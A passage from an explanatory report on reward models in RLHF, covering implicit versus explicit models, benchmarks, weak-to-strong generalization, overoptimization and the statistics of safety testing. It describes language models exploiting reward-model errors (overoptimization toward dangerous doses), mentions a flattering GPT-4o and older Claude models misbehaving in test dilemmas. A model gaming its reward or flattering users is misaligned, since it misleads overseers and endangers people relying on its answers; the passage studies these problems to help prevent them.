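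### What reward models pick up on

Two reward models can fit the same labels and rely on different features. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two types. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with an extra layer that outputs the score. An implicit reward model, the kind that DPO produces, has no extra layer. Its score is

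r(answer) = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

so an answer scores highly if training has made the language model more likely to write it.

Razin and colleagues trained both types on the same comparisons, starting from six small language models. The explicit models were usually more accurate on ordinary test data and on paraphrased or translated answers. The researchers attribute this to implicit models depending more on the exact words. Raising the score of one answer may leave the score of another answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. If raters have flagged an overdose in English, an explicit reward model is therefore the safer choice for recognising it in Swahili. Neither type is better for every kind of new case, though, because the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics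 or programming.

Explicit reward models also pick up superficial patterns. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, tried to reduce this by training a language model to write an evaluation of the answers before the reward model scores them. The training favors evaluations that make the correct ranking more probable. On data like the training data, the method's rank correlation with the correct order was higher than an ordinary reward model's for mathematics (0.69 versus 0.61) and for science and code (0.71 versus 0.60), but lower for safety comparisons (0.85 versus 0.93). Lee and colleagues report that the method also did better overall on unfamiliar benchmarks, but given the safety result, a developer should check it separately on dangerous answers.

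Before training, the researchers had small networks predict the rankings from surface statistics of the text, and discarded the 40% of examples that these networks predicted best. This is nearly the opposite of discarding or reversing labels that look wrong, as other methods do. If most raters preferred a fluent answer and missed its dangerous dose, the filter would tend to remove that comparison, because surface features predict the label easily. It would tend to keep a comparison in which raters noticed the dose and chose the clumsier answer. The researchers used the filtered data for every method they compared, so their results do not show how much the filter contributed.

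### Preferences that change with the request

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Each of the 1,097 items in their benchmark has four answers to one question, written in different styles, and prompts that make each answer the right one in turn. For instance, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suitable for a workshop with teenagers.

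The best of 24 reward models, a large general-purpose language model that ranked all four answers at once, picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompt twice without changing its meaning, the model gave the same ranking all three times for only 16.34% of prompts. A much smaller reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and gave consistent rankings for 57.95% of prompts.

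RMGAP tests varied style preferences rather than rare cases. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and none of the answers is meant to be harmful. Still, if a reward model has trouble applying a preference stated in the prompt, a developer has little reason to assume it will apply one it has to infer from a few pooled labels.

Inferring preferences from choices alone also has limits. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a model that sees some choices by a new person and predicts that person's next choice. They proved that, in their simplified one-layer version, the predictions stay wrong for some people however many choices the model sees. The model uses a fixed linear formula to infer preferences from choices, but the real relationship is curved, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers and little about how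 strongly they prefer it. Adding response times solves the problem in their theory, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. A more flexible model might not have the same limit. For raters with an unusual standard, such as nurses, a developer could record how long each rater takes to choose, which adds almost no expense.

### When a model does better than its labels

Pooled labels contain mistakes, so it matters whether a reward model learns the standard raters meant to apply or also learns their errors. The blood-cell classifiers missed fewer blasts than their training labels did, which shows that a model can improve on its raters, at least on images similar to those it was trained on.

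In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this with language models. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its imperfect predictions as labels for a much larger one, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the gap that the large model closed:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

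A small model might be right 60% of the time, and a large model trained on its labels 75% of the time. If the large model would have reached 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, probably because it already had some grasp of the task and needed the labels only to identify which task it was. In reward modeling with comparisons from ChatGPT's training data, the large model recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

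"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that adding a loss term that rewards the large model for confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels, raised the recovered share of the performance gap to nearly 80% on the language tasks. For dangerous doses, the term could help or hurt. It helps if the model knows the safe dose and the raters don't, but it strengthens the error if the model is confident that the fluent answer is better.

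Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula that explains when to expect an improvement. With plentiful data, and a model that is able to represent the truth,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher,

where all three are average squared differences. (The proof also requires that a blend of any two scoring rules available to the model is itself available.) Suppose raters' scores have a squared error of 4. If the trained model's scores differ from theirs by an average squared difference of 1, its own error is at most 3. If it reproduces their scores exactly, the formula guarantees no improvement at all.

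The formula therefore gives no reason to expect improvement on a systematic mistake that the model learns to reproduce, such as preferring the fluent answer. Burns and colleagues point out that this may be a bigger problem with human raters than in their experiments, because language models have read so much human writing that they can probably predict human errors well.

The reward model is especially likely to learn the systematic mistake when the cases that reveal it are rare. Suppose that in 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons the more accurate answer is also the more fluent one, and that in the other 100 the more fluent answer gives a dangerous dose. Even if raters label all 100 correctly, the rule "prefer the fluent answer" fits 99% of the data. If they get 30 of the 100 wrong, it fits 99.3%, and "prefer the accurate answer" fits 99.7%. That difference may be too small for the model to learn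 the second rule, which is harder. Adding comparisons where the two rules disagree would help more than improving the labels on those where they agree.

### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

Raters could also explain their choices. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that compared training on cases with training on the principles behind them. The aim was to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, so the models had apparently learned the cases without the general lesson.

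Training on quite different material carried over better to new cases. After a model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell almost to zero on the test, where it faced the dilemma itself. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

These experiments trained the assistant directly, without pooled ratings, so they are only suggestive about reward models. If the finding holds for them, a reward model would learn less from a label such as "dangerous" than from the same label with the reason that the dose exceeds the daily limit for someone of the patient's weight. That reason also applies to drugs that no rater has seen. Giving a reason takes raters more effort than clicking a label, and a majority's reasons can be as mistaken as its votes. A developer could have many raters vote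 and ask for reasons only on rare or divided cases, where reasons also help show which raters noticed the dose.

### How training turns rare errors into common ones

A reward model's rare errors become common once developers use it to train a language model, because training raises the probability of answers with high scores, including those that were scored too high. Researchers call this overoptimization.

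Suppose that 0.1% of a language model's answers to a medical question give a dangerous dose, and that the reward model scores them Δ points higher than the rest. In the idealised version of RLHF described earlier, training of strength β then multiplies their odds by e^(βΔ):

| Strength of training (β) | Dangerous answers if Δ = 4 | Dangerous answers if Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% |
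| 2 | 75% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 29% |

Using pooled labels to halve the reward model's error, from four points to two, therefore only delays the problem. Training makes the dangerous answers rarer only if the reward model scores them below the others. Systems that pick the best of several finished answers, as Supernotes does, have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it get the top score, the top-scoring answer out of 64 will have that flaw 6% of the time.

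In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured overoptimisation by using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against those. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell, as the language model produced answers that only the small models scored highly. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the overoptimisation.

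Overoptimization makes hidden errors easier to find, which helps a developer who has crowd raters. At β = 2 in the first column, three quarters of the answers give a dangerous dose, so a random sample of ten will almost certainly include several. Developers can therefore collect new ratings of the partly trained language model's answers, update the reward model and continue training. This works only if raters recognise the error. If they also prefer the fluent answer, each round of ratings will confirm the reward model's mistake, much as ratings from ChatGPT's users seemed to support the flattering version of GPT-4o.

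### Testing on whole kinds of case

The usual test, on a random sample of the labelled data, is a poor measure of how well the model handles new kinds of cases. If the data contain 100 answers about painkiller overdoses and the developer sets aside ten of them, the model has already learned to recognise the drugs from the other 90. A better test is to set aside a whole kind of case, such as every answer about heart drugs, and train on the rest. The choice of test data can change the conclusion. In the experiment with graded preferences, finer labels helped much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, where they barely mattered.

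The developer can then test three reward models on comparisons about heart-drug overdoses. Suppose a model trained without any overdose labels ranks 50% of them correctly, one trained on overdoses of other drugs ranks 62% correctly, and one trained on all kinds of overdose, including other heart-drug examples, ranks 80% correctly. The labels for other drugs then account for 12 points of the 30-point improvement, or 40%. If this share is high, the developer can spend the rating budget on a few kinds of case. If it is close to zero, every kind needs its own ratings, and the model will probably fail on kinds that nobody thought of.

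The test set also needs safe answers that look alarming, such as an unusually high but correct dose. Otherwise a reward model could pass by giving a low score to every answer that mentions a large number. Paraphrases and translations of the same answers would show whether the model depends on particular words. The labels should come from experts or reference works, because a test labelled by the same crowd would count the crowd's shared errors as correct.

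Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If a model fails on a share *f* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − f)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, it would still pass 300 tests in a row 4.9% of the time. After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general the limit is roughly 3/n:

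| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If raters decide what counts as a failure and notice only 40% of dangerous doses, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 2.5% after 300 tests with no reported failures.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Random sampling would yield too few dangerous doses, so most test cases will come from a screening model or from people who write them. Cases that neither source produces remain untested. Three hundred variations on the same 30 prompts may provide little more information than 30 tests. For kinds of cases that nobody has imagined, the limit depends on how many kinds the developer has held out. Suppose ten kinds are chosen at random from those that could arise, and each is held out in turn. A model that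 passes on all ten could still fail on up to 26% of the others.
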